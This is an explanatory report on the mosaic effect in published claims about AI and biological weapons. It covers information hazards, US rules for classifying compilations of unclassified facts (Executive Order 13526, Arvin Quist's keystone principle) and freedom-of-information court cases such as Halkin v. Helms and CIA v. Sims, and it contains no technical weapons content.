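# The mosaic effect in published claims about AI and biological weapons

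## What the mosaic effect is and why it matters for claims about AI and biological weapons

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of information that reveal little separately reveal something significant together, often when combined with facts that were already public. The idea comes from intelligence work. David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, called it "a basic precept of intelligence gathering". Because foreign analysts can combine American records in this way, US agencies have used the argument to withhold records that look harmless on their own. The same reasoning applies to what companies and researchers publish, including their warnings that AI could help someone make or use a biological weapon.

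A threat claim is a public statement that some actor could cause biological harm, in this report usually with the help of AI. The claim "AI could help terrorists make biological weapons" is too vague to check, because nobody can say what finding would show it to be wrong. Adding detail would fix this, and critics are entitled to ask for it, but each detail is also a small fact about how an attack might go, which readers can combine with details from other publishers. Claimants therefore have to choose between asking the public to take the danger on trust and publishing enough detail to be checked, which may supply part of a guide to an attack.

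### Four details that make a claim checkable

A threat claim may fix four details: the type of actor, the broad category of agent, the stage of the effort, and the scale of harm. These are its specification fields. Here is an invented claim that fills all four and names no agent:

> With a chatbot's help, a small group without state backing could plan an attack using an agent that governments already control, and cause hundreds of casualties.

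The actor is a small group without state support. The agent category is "agents that governments already control", which is very broad. The stage is planning alone, and the scale is hundreds of casualties. A claimant can leave any of these fields blank or fill it loosely. For example, "a non-state actor" covers far more people than "a small group".

Once a claimant has filled in the fields for actor, stage, agent category and scale, someone else can design a test of the claim. The test should measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. The actor determines whom the tester should recruit and what the comparison group may use. The stage determines the task, the agent category limits the subject matter, and the scale gives some idea of how well participants would have to do before the result mattered. If a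 field is blank, the tester must guess, and a finding of no uplift then settles very little because the claimant can always answer that the tester recruited the wrong people or set the wrong task.

Policymakers also have a reason to want the fields filled. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, argued in an explainer from around the time of the 2023 US executive order on AI that specific scenarios and actors need separate assessment, because a safeguard that works in one case is unlikely to work for every actor. It urged governments to define their scenarios of concern clearly and design policies to fit them. The explainer is old by AI standards, but this part of the argument does not depend on what any particular model can do. A government told only that "AI raises biological risk" does not know whether to spend its money on screening purchases, training laboratory staff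 or something else.

Vagueness also harms public debate. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complained that calling something an "info hazard" ends conversations about biological risk by fiat, since the person who does so can say that the reasons are hazardous too. Pozen made a similar charge against government agencies, whose mosaic claims he found "unfalsifiable" in practice. A vague threat claim can leave the public unable to check either the danger or the claimant's reason for keeping it vague.

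### How a true statement can do harm

The worry about a detail as bland as "the planning stage" rests on the concept of an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False alarms can also do damage, but Bostrom deliberately left them out of the definition.

Bostrom then distinguished between forms of hazardous information. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint for a weapon. An idea hazard can come from a general idea alone, because a suitably prepared developer can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone merely points to a potent idea that is already known. Bostrom explains that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm and faces a vast search for the best one, so anything that narrows the search helps the adversary.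 So the more closely defenders focus their discussion on their own worst weaknesses, the more useful that discussion becomes to an enemy.

None of the four specification fields contains data in Bostrom's sense. The invented claim above includes no blueprint or recipe, and neither would a more precisely worded version. A threat claim can therefore be hazardous only because it conveys an idea, directs attention, or can be combined with data that someone else has published.

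That complicates the most natural test for a disclosure, which is to compare it with the public baseline, meaning what a reader could already find. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, adopt a version of this test. They treat information as high risk only if it gives a significant capacity to cause harm beyond what is already widely available. Bostrom warned that further discussion of a public idea can add to the danger by making the idea more salient. The two positions are compatible, but a reviewer who applies only the baseline test will catch new content and miss the selection of facts, which is most of what someone making a threat claim does.

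How hazardous a fact is also depends on who learns it. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state but harmless in the hands of a would-be bioterrorist, who may lack the money, equipment, time or practical skill to use it. If the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, they argue, publishing an easily discovered fact does little harm, because those adversaries probably know it or soon will, and it helps defenders. Publishing the same fact can be risky if the likely adversaries are numerous and unsophisticated, since many of them would never have found it alone. A reviewer therefore has to specify the expected readers before judging how hazardous a detail is. Crawford and colleagues add readers who mean no harm, such as a careless person who is able to carry out an idea but may never have thought of it until a careful person wrote it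 down.

Lewis and colleagues come closest to the mosaic effect when they consider projects that require several pieces of information. Each piece is less hazardous the more of the other pieces remain unknown, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous because disclosing it removes the most difficulty. If that is right, the hazard of a sentence depends partly on what else has been published, and it can rise after publication when another author supplies a missing piece.

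Crawford and colleagues give a toy example, with an invented country and disease, of how this can happen among well-meaning people. One researcher publishes a report on a weak point in the country's defences and deliberately leaves out the methods. A second researcher, also hoping to prevent harm, publishes a paper that works out the methods, so the first researcher's omission no longer protects the public.

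### Compilations, associations and mosaics

Writers on secrecy have several terms for the ways harmless items can become sensitive, and they often use them interchangeably. The differences between these ways matter because each calls for a different kind of review.

A compilation is a set of existing items of information gathered into one document. The Department of Justice's *National Security Classification And Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act*, a set of training slides for officials who answer public requests for government records, gives the example of an intern called Ignacio. He collects unclassified data on international terrorism from colleagues around his agency and puts it into a report. When his superiors read the draft, they notice trends that emerge from the way he has combined the data, and they realise that publishing the report would harm national security. Anyone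 with the right knowledge could see those trends by reading the whole report, without any other source.

An association is a sensitive link between two items that are each harmless alone. Two items are enough. In *Classification of Associations of Information*, a chapter that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online, the classification specialist Arvin Quist gives the example of an unclassified report whose distribution list includes the manager of a secret project. If the project's interest in the subject is secret, the name reveals it. An expert's visit to a secret site can do the same, so visitors to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, often travelled under assumed names.

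Quist warns against confusing associations with compilations, and in the next chapter, *Classification of Compilations of Information*, he blames many disagreements among specialists on loose use of the word "compilation". The executive order that governs US classification, as the Department of Justice quotes it, blurs the distinction by using one term to define the other. It allows agencies to classify a compilation if it "reveals an additional association or relationship". The nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), define the terms separately. An association is two or more facts that yield a classified statement when combined in a specific way, while a compilation is a large number of often similar pieces of information that gain value from their selection, arrangement or completeness.

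A mosaic in the strict sense requires outside information. The Department of Justice's second character, Faisal, handles records requests at a national security agency and receives one for logs of administrative tracking numbers. Each number includes a geographic abbreviation and is listed with a date. No single number is classified and, unlike in Ignacio's case, the log as a whole does not create a classified picture either. But Faisal realises that a member of the public could combine the dates and places with publicly available information, and that the log might be the missing piece. According to the department, courts have accepted that an agency may sometimes withhold such a record.

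Faisal has a harder job than Ignacio's superiors, who could find the danger by reading what was in front of them. He has to think of facts that are not in the log, judge whether an outsider would find them, and guess what the outsider would conclude. He may miss an outside fact that makes the log dangerous, or imagine one that does not exist and withhold a harmless record. Jaffer (2010) observed in *The Mosaic Theory* that nobody disputes the theory as a statement about the world, but that people usually put it forward as an argument. Showing that this log would combine with those facts is much harder than agreeing that items of information sometimes combine, particularly when the person making the argument does not want to name the facts.

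Most threat claims about AI resemble Faisal's log. An AI developer may make one in a system card, its report on a model's tested capabilities and safeguards. Its staff can check the card for compilations and associations before releasing it, but they cannot control what a rival, a journalist or an academic has published or will publish next. A reader can also compare two disclosures to infer something that appears in neither, which is called differencing. If a firm publishes its total payroll in March and again in April, and the only change in between is that one person joined, subtracting one figure from the other gives that person's salary. A reviewer who approved each figure separately would have no reason to object to either.

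A reference work that gathered the contested details of past biological and nuclear disputes would itself be a compilation, selected and arranged by someone who had read them all. The following sections therefore report how people judged each disclosure and leave out the disputed technical content.

### Consequences and means

Of the four specification fields, the type of actor and the scale of harm concern consequences, meaning who might carry out an attack and how bad it would be. The agent category and the stage concern means, or what the attacker would use and which part of the work the AI would assist. If only details about means can add up to help for an attacker, a claimant could escape the dilemma by being exact about the actor and the scale but general about the agent and the stage, which would still give critics something to examine.

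There are good reasons for a published claim to name the type of actor and the scale of harm. Attackers already know what type of actor they are, and a casualty figure contains no instructions. Defenders and legislators can do a lot with these two details alone, since a lone amateur and a state programme call for different responses.

But the two kinds of field may not be separable, because details about consequences can imply details about means. Only some means are open to a given actor, and only some would produce harm on a given scale. A reader who knows the actor and the scale can rule out some means, and can rule out more with each claim that specifies either one more precisely. Lewis and colleagues also mention two historical cases in which public statements seem to have done harm without conveying any technique. Japan learned from the public renunciation of biological weapons in the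 Geneva protocols that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. These remarks are brief and rely on other people's histories, and such motives are hard to establish. Still, both learned something about consequences, either that the weapons worked or that a powerful enemy feared them.

Withholding the means from the public also does not prevent others from checking them. Under managed access, a publisher releases sensitive material only to vetted people who request it. Lewis and colleagues include verifying who is accessing information among their options between full openness and secrecy. Vetted reviewers could then test the detailed claim while everyone else reads the general one. The public would still have to trust that the danger is real, but they would be relying on more people than the claimant.

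Whether it is safe to publish the actor and the scale depends partly on what counts as help. On the account above, al-Qaeda gained a reason to try but no knowledge of how to succeed. If giving someone a reason to try counts as help, publishing any field carries some risk. If only guidance counts, the risk comes mainly from the agent category and the stage, and its size depends on how much a reader can infer about them from details that seemed to concern only the outcome.

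## The US classification rule for compilations of unclassified facts

American officials have argued since at least the 1950s about whether a collection of harmless records can be a secret. The current rule is section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the Obama administration's order on classifying national security information. It lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if, taken together, they show a further "association or relationship" that satisfies two conditions. The link must meet the order's usual standards for classification, and no single item may already give it away.

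The first condition applies the same tests as for any other secret. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision, and the government must own, produce or control the information. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause, so it is not enough to assert that the items reveal something when combined. Officials normally have to mark a classified document with a concise reason, but they may omit it if it would reveal other classified information, so outsiders may never see the reasoning.

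The second condition limits Section 1.7(e) to facts that a reader could not find in any single item. If one record already gives away the secret, officials should classify that record, wherever it is filed.

Section 1.7(e) appears not to cover an AI developer that compiles published research into a system card, because the government neither owns nor controls the material. Officials have faced the developer's problem for much longer, though, and some of them recorded their reasoning.

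The order was still in force in December 2026, as far as official publications show. A Department of Justice guide, which mainly covers the period up to November 2022, notes that the Trump and Biden administrations kept it. In March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, told agencies that the order governs classified information on AI systems as it does elsewhere (ISOO, 2026). In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), which introduces a notice of 17 August, ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, wrote that the order defines the classification rules.

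The most recent evidence that the order has not been replaced is indirect. In early December, ISOO's list of current notices still included a 2017 notice on classification by compilation, and nothing on the list indicated a replacement. A new order frequently repeals the policies of earlier ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2010 report *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, so a successor would probably have left some trace there.

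### Quist's argument for leaving compilations unclassified

In June 1991, eighteen years before Obama signed the order, Arvin Quist argued for a rule that looks like its opposite. Quist was a classification officer at the K-25 site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which a contractor ran for the Department of Energy. He made the argument in a paper he wrote there, which FAS hosts, and later repeated it in his book chapter on compilations. President Reagan's 1982 order, then in force, did not settle the matter, and specialists disagreed about it.

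Quist first argued that if the government does not protect the individual items, an adversary can collect them and make the same compilation. Classifying the government's copy then costs money and protects nothing. It also damages the system's credibility, because people who see officials classify obviously available information have less reason to respect classification where it matters.

Quist's main premise comes from the Department of Energy's classification guides, and specialists sometimes call it the keystone principle. It forbids dividing classified nuclear information so that every part, including the context, is unclassified. Quist compares this to cutting a classified photograph into jigsaw pieces, where at least one key piece must stay secret so that nobody can complete the picture from the others. He concludes that if every piece really is unclassified, combining them cannot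 reveal a secret. If a compilation does seem to reveal one, he reasons that an earlier classification decision was wrong and that one or more of the pieces should be classified.

In 1959, the Atomic Energy Commission, the department's predecessor, applied the same reasoning to quantities. A single production or shipping record might cover so little material that officials would leave it unclassified, but enough of these records together would reveal an important total. The commission therefore classified enough of the individual records that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

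This argument infers what can happen from what officials must do. The keystone principle is an instruction, and people can fail to follow it. Quist allows for that by saying that the pieces are "truly" unclassified only if nobody has made an error, but this makes his conclusion true by definition. Any compilation that reveals a secret becomes proof of an earlier error, so no example could count against the rule.

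Looking for combinations of facts before releasing the first piece is still good advice. Quist tells classifiers to assume that whoever receives an item is an expert in the field and knows all the related unclassified information. In support, he cites *Halkin v. Helms*, a 1978 opinion that compares intelligence gathering to building a mosaic. A classifier who followed that standard would catch many dangerous combinations early.

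The advice suits an owner who has all the information and decides which parts to release, and nobody is in that position with published work on biological weapons. Even the government can seldom take back what it has released. Under the 2009 order, officials may reclassify properly released information only if, among other conditions, they can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it.

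Quist's rule for compilations follows from the keystone principle, with a qualification about what the compiler adds. A compilation should be unclassified if all its components, again including context, are unclassified and the compiler has added no substantive information. His examples of compilations with nothing added are a township map of land ownership drawn from public records, a table of road distances between cities, and a list of one agency's report titles for a year. Clerical staff could produce all of these. They are useful because of their form and contain no information that was not in the sources.

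The rule differs for a compilation that needed an expert. Quist's example is the *Handbook of Chemistry and Physics*, whose editors used their judgement to choose reliable values from a larger body of data. He also counts review articles that comment on the accuracy of earlier work. In such cases officials should classify the result if the expert's addition is itself a secret, or if it becomes one when a reader connects it with the existing material. Selection alone can be the addition, so this part of the rule is stricter than it looks. If a specialist reads two thousand papers and lists the twenty that can be trusted, the list contains only titles, but it conveys a judgement that no single paper contains. Threat claims are largely selections of this sort, usually made by experts.

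Quist then considered an exception for compilations that took a great deal of work. Governments sometimes classify scientific data that an adversary could obtain by known methods, only to make the adversary spend the effort. A Manhattan Project guideline set the threshold for substantial effort at 15 person-years. By analogy, officials might classify a laborious compilation if an adversary would need about as much work to reproduce it.

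He rejected the exception on two grounds. First, obtaining scientific data takes expertise even when the method is well known, whereas the compilations in question need only patience. Second, he pointed to private law, since most federal appeals courts held that labour alone did not earn a compilation copyright, and trade secret law gave no weight to the effort of rearranging public information.

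The comparison with copyright is the weakest part of the paper. Copyright determines who may profit from a work, while classification is supposed to depend on whether an enemy would benefit from seeing it. An enemy who is spared 15 years of clerical work does benefit, because the clerks can do other work. Quist's opening argument, that classifying a compilation gives little protection if the items are easy to find, is a better reply. But it depends on how easy they are to find, so it cannot support a rule that ignores effort altogether.

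### Where the sum of zeros fails

Quist also gave an arithmetic argument. The order then in force, like the present one, had three levels of classification: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for the gravest damage. If releasing one Confidential item does 1 unit of damage, releasing an unclassified item does 0, because by definition it does no damage. Any number of unclassified items therefore still adds up to 0, so there is nothing to classify.

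This works only if damages add, and they don't always. Suppose an official wants to hide a single digit, 7. She picks another digit at random, say 4, adds the two, and keeps only the last digit of the sum, which is 1. One office publishes the 4 and another publishes the 1. Either number alone is compatible with every secret digit from 0 to 9, so it reveals nothing about the 7. Anyone who has both numbers and knows the method can recover the 7. If revealing the 7 would do 100 units of damage, each publication does none by itself, but the two together do 100.

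In general, the damage from two items A and B is

D(A and B) = D(A) + D(B) + I(A, B),

where I is the damage that comes only from having both. To call the items unclassified sets the first two terms to zero and says nothing about the third. Anyone who claims a mosaic effect is claiming that the third term is large. Quist's own comparison with trade secrets points the same way, because he quotes a court's view that a unique combination of publicly known components can be a protectable secret if it gives a competitive advantage.

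A defender of Quist could repair the sum by using his assumption about the well-informed reader and scoring each item by the damage it adds to what is already public. The 4 then scores 0, and the 1, which appears second, scores 100. These scores add up to the total, and if every item in a series scores 0, the compilation is harmless. But the argument then no longer saves labour, because a classifier can score the second item 0 only after checking it against the first, which is a review of the combination. If the two offices publish on the same day, each can check its digit against everything public the day before, find no added damage, and score it 0.

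A second problem is that unclassified items may each do a little damage. The present order tells officials not to classify information if there is significant doubt about the need, so some items with small or uncertain risks will always be unclassified. Those risks can add up even when combining the items reveals nothing new. Quist noted a version of this problem in a footnote, writing that if classifiers balance risks against benefits, the risks of several items may be independent while their benefits overlap. As an invented example, ten reports might each carry a risk of 1 and a public benefit of 3, so each would pass on its own. If all ten provide the same benefit, releasing them together gives a total benefit of 3 and a total risk of 10.

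Quist did add damages for compilations of items that were already classified. On his scale a Confidential item scores 1, a Secret item 100 and a Top Secret item 10,000. A hundred different Confidential items would do as much damage as one Secret item, so a document containing all of them ought to be Secret. The usual practice is to give a document the level of its most highly classified item. Quist thought the additive rule sound in theory but recommended against it as unworkable. For example, one report might contain 60 Confidential items and another 50. An employee cleared only for Confidential information could properly read both, but would then hold 110 items, which the rule would treat as Secret. The security department would have to raise the employee's clearance or punish whoever supplied the second report.

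Quist also recognised that the damage from disclosing several items together can be less than the sum of the damage from each. For example, a list of 100 codes that all open the same computer system should not become Secret, because an adversary needs only one of them. He did not similarly account for interactions between items that make the combined damage greater than the sum.

In a note to his discussion of the additive rule, Quist cited a puzzle from a 1982 article by E. Smith in a classification journal. In the puzzle, the location of one American missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified, and the question is whether a list of 23, 498 or 499 locations is classified. On the zero-sum argument, the full list is unclassified too. For comparison, suppose that disclosing each location does damage of 0.2, an invented figure that keeps a single location below the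 Confidential threshold of 1.

| Locations on the list | Total at 0 each | Total at 0.2 each | Level at 0.2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | Unclassified |
| 23 | 0 | 4.6 | Confidential |
| 498 | 0 | 99.6 | Confidential |
| 499 | 0 | 99.8 | Confidential |
| 500 | 0 | 100 | Secret |

Small damages thus answer each of Smith's questions, but not very well. An enemy who knows 499 locations is practically as well off as one who knows all 500, yet the classification level changes at the last silo. The real damage probably doesn't rise in a straight line either. One location is of little use to someone planning to destroy the whole force, and the value of the list may climb steeply somewhere in the middle. An official could draw a better curve, but would have to guess its shape, and somebody could still stop one location short of any threshold.

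Quist would reject the premise of Smith's puzzle. In his view, either the locations matter and officials should classify enough of them, or the full list is harmless. If the smallest sensitive list had 23 locations, the Atomic Energy Commission's 1959 approach would allow at most 22 to be unclassified and require officials to classify the other 478. This approach is consistent but hard to carry out for sites that neighbours can see.

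The test in Section 1.7(e) is whether a compilation reveals an additional association or relationship. A list of 23 silos chosen at random may reveal none, whereas a list of 23 that all answer to one command might reveal how the force is organised. This seems a better test than counting locations, but each official must still judge each document.

Vague thresholds also cause a legal problem. In his book chapter, Quist describes guides for communications security equipment under which each inventory report was unclassified but a "substantially complete" listing for a facility was classified. That could mean 75% of the items or 95%. Most people who apply such guides have authority only to carry forward decisions that someone else has made. Settling what "substantially complete" means is a new decision, which the rules don't allow them to make.

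### The Defense Department's "added factor"

The Defense Department started from the same presumption as Quist but took a different view. Its 1982 regulation held that compilations of unclassified items should normally stay unclassified, but that officials might need to classify one in unusual circumstances if the combination provided "an added factor". Supporters argued that a compilation sometimes reveals a fact that nobody could see in the separate items, and that this fact can be as damaging as any other secret.

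The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose guidance Quist thought similar to his own rule, gave two examples of such a factor. One is that the compilation represents an official evaluation, which fits Quist's category of expert judgement. The other is that the information is complete for its intended purpose, which fits that category poorly. Someone who has pieced together 480 silo locations from maps doesn't know whether there are 20 more or none. An official list of all 500 settles this, so its completeness is new information, but adding it takes no expertise. An adversary could also collect every entry without learning that the list is complete, so the argument that the enemy could do the same compiling fails here.

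Quist suspected that the Defense Department's position came partly from its long practice of marking each paragraph of a document with its own classification. The Department of Energy did not do this for nuclear weapons information, partly because a paragraph's status can depend on the paragraphs around it. Quist reasoned that an official who judges paragraphs one at a time will miss connections between them, and will then need a theory of compilations to correct the mistake. He admitted that this was an oversimplification. If he was right, the present order needs its compilation clause because the order generally requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified.

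He also found critics of the practice within the department. In 1956 a committee of four retired senior officers, led by former assistant secretary of defense Charles Coolidge, reviewed the department's classification and cited the classification of compiled unclassified data as an "attempt to do the impossible".

### Four lawsuits

Quist compared his rule with four lawsuits over Freedom of Information Act requests and found that none contradicted it. All four came before the 2009 order, so the judges were not applying section 1.7(e), but the cases show how well each side's argument worked when applied to real documents.

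*Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976) concerned a bulletin that indexed the titles of technical reports on military research. The titles were unclassified, even when the reports were classified. The department had issued the indexes as unclassified for several years, then began to classify them because it believed the titles together revealed the direction of defence research. A federal district court ordered it to release all the unclassified entries, which meant every title, and the department released the whole document.

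Quist counted this as support, while acknowledging that the court never decided whether the compilation was properly classified. The support is weak, because a judge who asks about each entry separately does not consider what the entries reveal together. Quist's argument about the department's fear is stronger. If the trends needed protecting, he wrote, officials should have classified the titles that revealed them, since an adversary could otherwise collect the titles and find the trends.

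In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), the requester wanted the number and exact titles of the study and decision memoranda that the council had issued since 20 January 1969. The council refused, and did so again when he asked for only the unclassified titles. Its staff secretary told the court that the complete set would let a foreign analyst identify the issues that most concerned the United States and see how the president dealt with them. The court upheld the refusal but left open a later claim for an existing list of edited titles in scrambled order.

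Quist reads the dates and chronological order as adding substantive information, which puts the case outside his rule. That is hard to reconcile with his own examples. A clerk could have sorted the titles by date, which takes no more expertise than sorting residents by name, and he treated the latter as a mere change of form. The order mattered because a reader could associate it with outside facts about world events and infer what had worried the White House and when. Of the four cases, *Halperin* best supports the Defense Department's view.

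The Department of Justice cites a similar 2017 ruling under the present order. A district court accepted the government's reasons for withholding printouts from Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The government had explained how the printouts could reveal national security information that was not evident from the documents "in isolation".

*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) is the case closest to the silo puzzle. A newspaper reporter asked for the Army's ratings of all 168 of its major combat units in four resource areas, 672 ratings in total. An Army regulation stated that the ratings of a single unit were unclassified. The Army argued that the regulation referred only to the raw data, and that the full set was in any case a compilation with an added factor. The district court ordered release, pointing out that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. The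 Army answered that it would have noticed such an attempt early and refused.

With that answer the Army conceded that it would release its ratings only until somebody asked for too many. By Quist's principles the ratings were never truly unclassified, and the Army seems to have agreed. Immediately after first refusing the reporter, it changed the regulation to make even a single unit's ratings Confidential, as the keystone principle requires. Under the present order, an agency that wanted to classify undisclosed information after a request would have to do so document by document, with the agency's head, its deputy head or a designated senior official taking part in or directing the work.

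The appeals court reversed the decision. It deferred heavily to the Army's reading of its own regulation and relied on statements from three generals that the Army had always treated the information as classified. It also accepted the argument about the added factor. Quist held that *Taylor* was consistent with his rule because the court had found such a factor, but he objected in a footnote that the factor, the Army's combat potential, was only what a reader could deduce from the ratings. The objection conflicts with his claim of consistency. If a deduction from the items counts as something added, his rule forbids almost nothing, and if it does not, the court upheld the secrecy of a compilation that his rule would have released.

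The Defense Department was again in court over its bulletins of technical reports in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), this time relying openly on the compilation theory. The district court ruled for the department without a trial. The appeals court also accepted the theory but described it as classification in context. Quist replied that context had always been a legitimate reason to classify because it falls under associations.

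Much of the dispute is about words. If every compilation that reveals a new fact is an association, then Quist's rule applies only to compilations that reveal nothing new, and few people would want to classify those. The "additional association or relationship" in Section 1.7(e) covers the same cases as his exception. The remaining difference is the remedy. The section allows an agency to leave the pieces public and classify the list, which Quist thought futile because an adversary could rebuild the list from the pieces.

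Whether he was right depends on how much of a particular list is already available. In the *American Friends* case, the appeals court set aside the judgment and sent the case back for several findings of fact, including whether a significant number of the bulletins' entries also appeared in a government catalogue available in public libraries. While the case was pending, the department replaced the bulletins with a publication that left out some of the information. The committee asked for the old bulletins with similar omissions, and the district court denied the request without filing a written opinion. Quist, who learned of the denial from the committee's lawyer, reports no finding on how much of the bulletins a library user could have reconstructed.

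## The mosaic argument in freedom-of-information lawsuits

A judge can settle some disputes over a compilation by comparing it with its sources, but often has nothing to compare when an agency argues that a harmless record would become harmful if combined with facts held elsewhere.

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, anyone may request federal records, and agencies may refuse only under nine exemptions. If the requester sues, the agency must prove to a judge that an exemption applies. Between 1972 and 2003, judges came to treat the mosaic argument as a reason to ask agencies for less proof. They took the argument's most quoted sentence from a case that did not involve a records request.

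### A sentence about a former spy's book

Victor Marchetti worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969 and rose to be executive assistant to its deputy director. He had promised in writing not to reveal classified information. By 1972 he had published a novel about a fictional intelligence agency and an article criticising the CIA, and he was offering publishers a book about his career. The government asked a court to make him submit his writing for approval before publication. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit appeals court enforced his promise, but only for classified information that was not already public.

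Chief Judge Clement Haynsworth then explained why judges should not ask whether the CIA had been right to classify an item. He wrote that the significance of one item often depends on knowledge of many others, and that what "may seem trivial to the uninformed" may matter a great deal to someone with a broad view. Judges could not learn enough about foreign intelligence to tell which items mattered. They could ask only whether an item was classified and whether it was already public.

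Judge Braxton Craven agreed with the outcome but not with this reasoning. He would have presumed that a classification was reasonable and required the challenger to prove otherwise, but he could not accept "a flat rule that it may never be attempted". Later events give him some support. The government first demanded 339 deletions from the book that Marchetti eventually published, then cut the number to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. The government may have asked for more than it expected to get, or officials may have marked too much, but either way it dropped about half of the items it had called classified.

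Two years after the ruling, Congress went further than Craven for FOIA requests. The 1974 amendments left judges to decide for themselves whether an agency had properly classified a record, but the legislators who negotiated the text expected judges to give "substantial weight" to the agency's sworn explanation.

The mosaic argument reappeared in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a surveillance lawsuit in the D.C. Circuit. The plaintiffs, 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War, believed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their international messages without warrants, and they wanted the agency to confirm it. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, a rule that lets it keep military and diplomatic secrets out of court. It argued that even answering the complaint would reveal what the NSA could collect and analyse.

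The trial judge let the part of the case about one of the NSA's two programmes continue because some facts about that programme were already public. The D.C. Circuit reversed him. Nobody had disclosed whose messages the NSA had intercepted, and the court thought that a foreign service could combine those identities with other facts. It compared this to building a mosaic, a comparison that Quist later cited. Without an answer from the NSA, the plaintiffs could not show that anyone had spied on them. Three of the circuit's judges wanted to rehear the case, including Bazelon, who put the government's "privilege" in quotation marks in *On Petition for Rehearing En Banc*.

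The Supreme Court considered the argument in a FOIA case, *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA programme of experiments in changing human behaviour. The CIA relied on a statute that required its director to protect intelligence sources. It withheld the names of institutions as well as researchers, because an outsider who knew the institution could work out who the researcher was. The Court ruled unanimously for the CIA, although two justices agreed only with the result. The majority reasoned that the director knew "the whole picture" and judges did not. The requesters pointed out that the CIA had already named many of the institutions, and the Court answered that a government may release some facts deliberately to send a message.

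Even without a broad view, a judge can easily see the inference in *Sims*, that an institution's name, together with a staff directory and a list of publications, might identify a scientist. But the Court defended its ruling in much wider terms and quoted *Halkin*, which had repeated Haynsworth's sentence about the uninformed. The Court thus took a sentence written in 1972 to explain why judges should not review secrecy decisions and used it in 1985 to explain why they should defer to officials in reviews that Congress had told them to carry out.

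### One declaration, two appeals courts

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government closed the deportation hearings of immigrants it considered of "special interest" to its investigation. Dale Watson, a senior FBI official, supported the closures in a declaration describing what terrorists might learn from evidence aired in public, such as how someone had entered the country or what the government knew about members of a cell. News organisations sued, and in 2002 two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions.

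In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, the Sixth Circuit accepted that judges should defer to the executive on terrorism, but it held that the First Amendment forbade the government to close all these deportation hearings at once. It reasoned that deportation hearings resemble criminal trials, which the public has a right to attend. The judges also worried that the government could use the mosaic argument to close any proceeding that touched on national security. Officials could still ask to close a particular hearing.

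The Third Circuit upheld the closures in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*. It conceded that Watson's predictions were "to some degree speculative" but was reluctant to examine their credibility. According to Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory*, the court reasoned that evidence presented at a hearing could help terrorists avoid detection, and that missing evidence could show them what investigators had not yet found.

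Neither court denied that pieces of evidence can reveal more together than separately. The Sixth Circuit asked whether closing fewer hearings would protect the investigation, which requires an official to say which hearings would be dangerous to open. The Third Circuit asked only whether the official's concern seemed credible, and almost any mosaic claim will pass that test.

### The detainees' names

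Meanwhile, the Center for National Security Studies and other groups had asked the Department of Justice for the names of everyone it had detained in the same investigation, along with their places and dates of arrest, dates of release, charges, and lawyers' names. Press reports had described mistreatment, and the groups suspected that the government was holding people without good cause or access to counsel.

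The department withheld most of this under FOIA's exemption for law-enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings", rather than the exemption for classified records. It again relied on Watson's declaration, along with one from James Reynolds, who headed the department's terrorism section. Watson and Reynolds said that releasing the details would show terrorists the direction and progress of the investigation and let them intimidate detainees or plant false evidence.

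The trial judge, Gladys Kessler, ordered the department to release the names of the detainees and their lawyers, though any detainee could opt out. She let the department withhold the dates and places. She held that an agency could use the mosaic argument only for classified records.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003), two of three judges ruled that the department could withhold the detainees' names as well. Judge David Sentelle wrote that deference depends on the danger from disclosure, whichever exemption the agency cites. A terrorist group would generally know where its members had been around 11 September, so it could use a complete list to see which of them investigators had found, which they had missed, and where they were looking. The court also let the department withhold the lawyers' names, because reporters could call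 the lawyers and rebuild the list.

Sentelle's argument is strongest when a list reveals something by being complete, as with the list of missile silos. Terrorists could infer from a complete list of detainees that any member not on it had escaped notice. The groups that sued replied that terrorists probably already knew who was in custody. Sentelle said the court could not assess this, and that an official list would remove any doubt.

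Judge David Tatel dissented. He had no doubt that the department could withhold some of the information, but he thought it had to specify which. By the last official count, in November 2001, the government had detained 1,182 people. When the groups sued, it had charged 108 of them with federal crimes, only one in connection with the attacks. Reynolds conceded that some detainees had turned out to be innocent and to know nothing useful. Tatel asked what terrorists could learn from a list of people they did not know. The majority suggested that such detainees might have known the hijackers or attended the same mosques. Tatel answered that, if so, Reynolds should have said so under oath.

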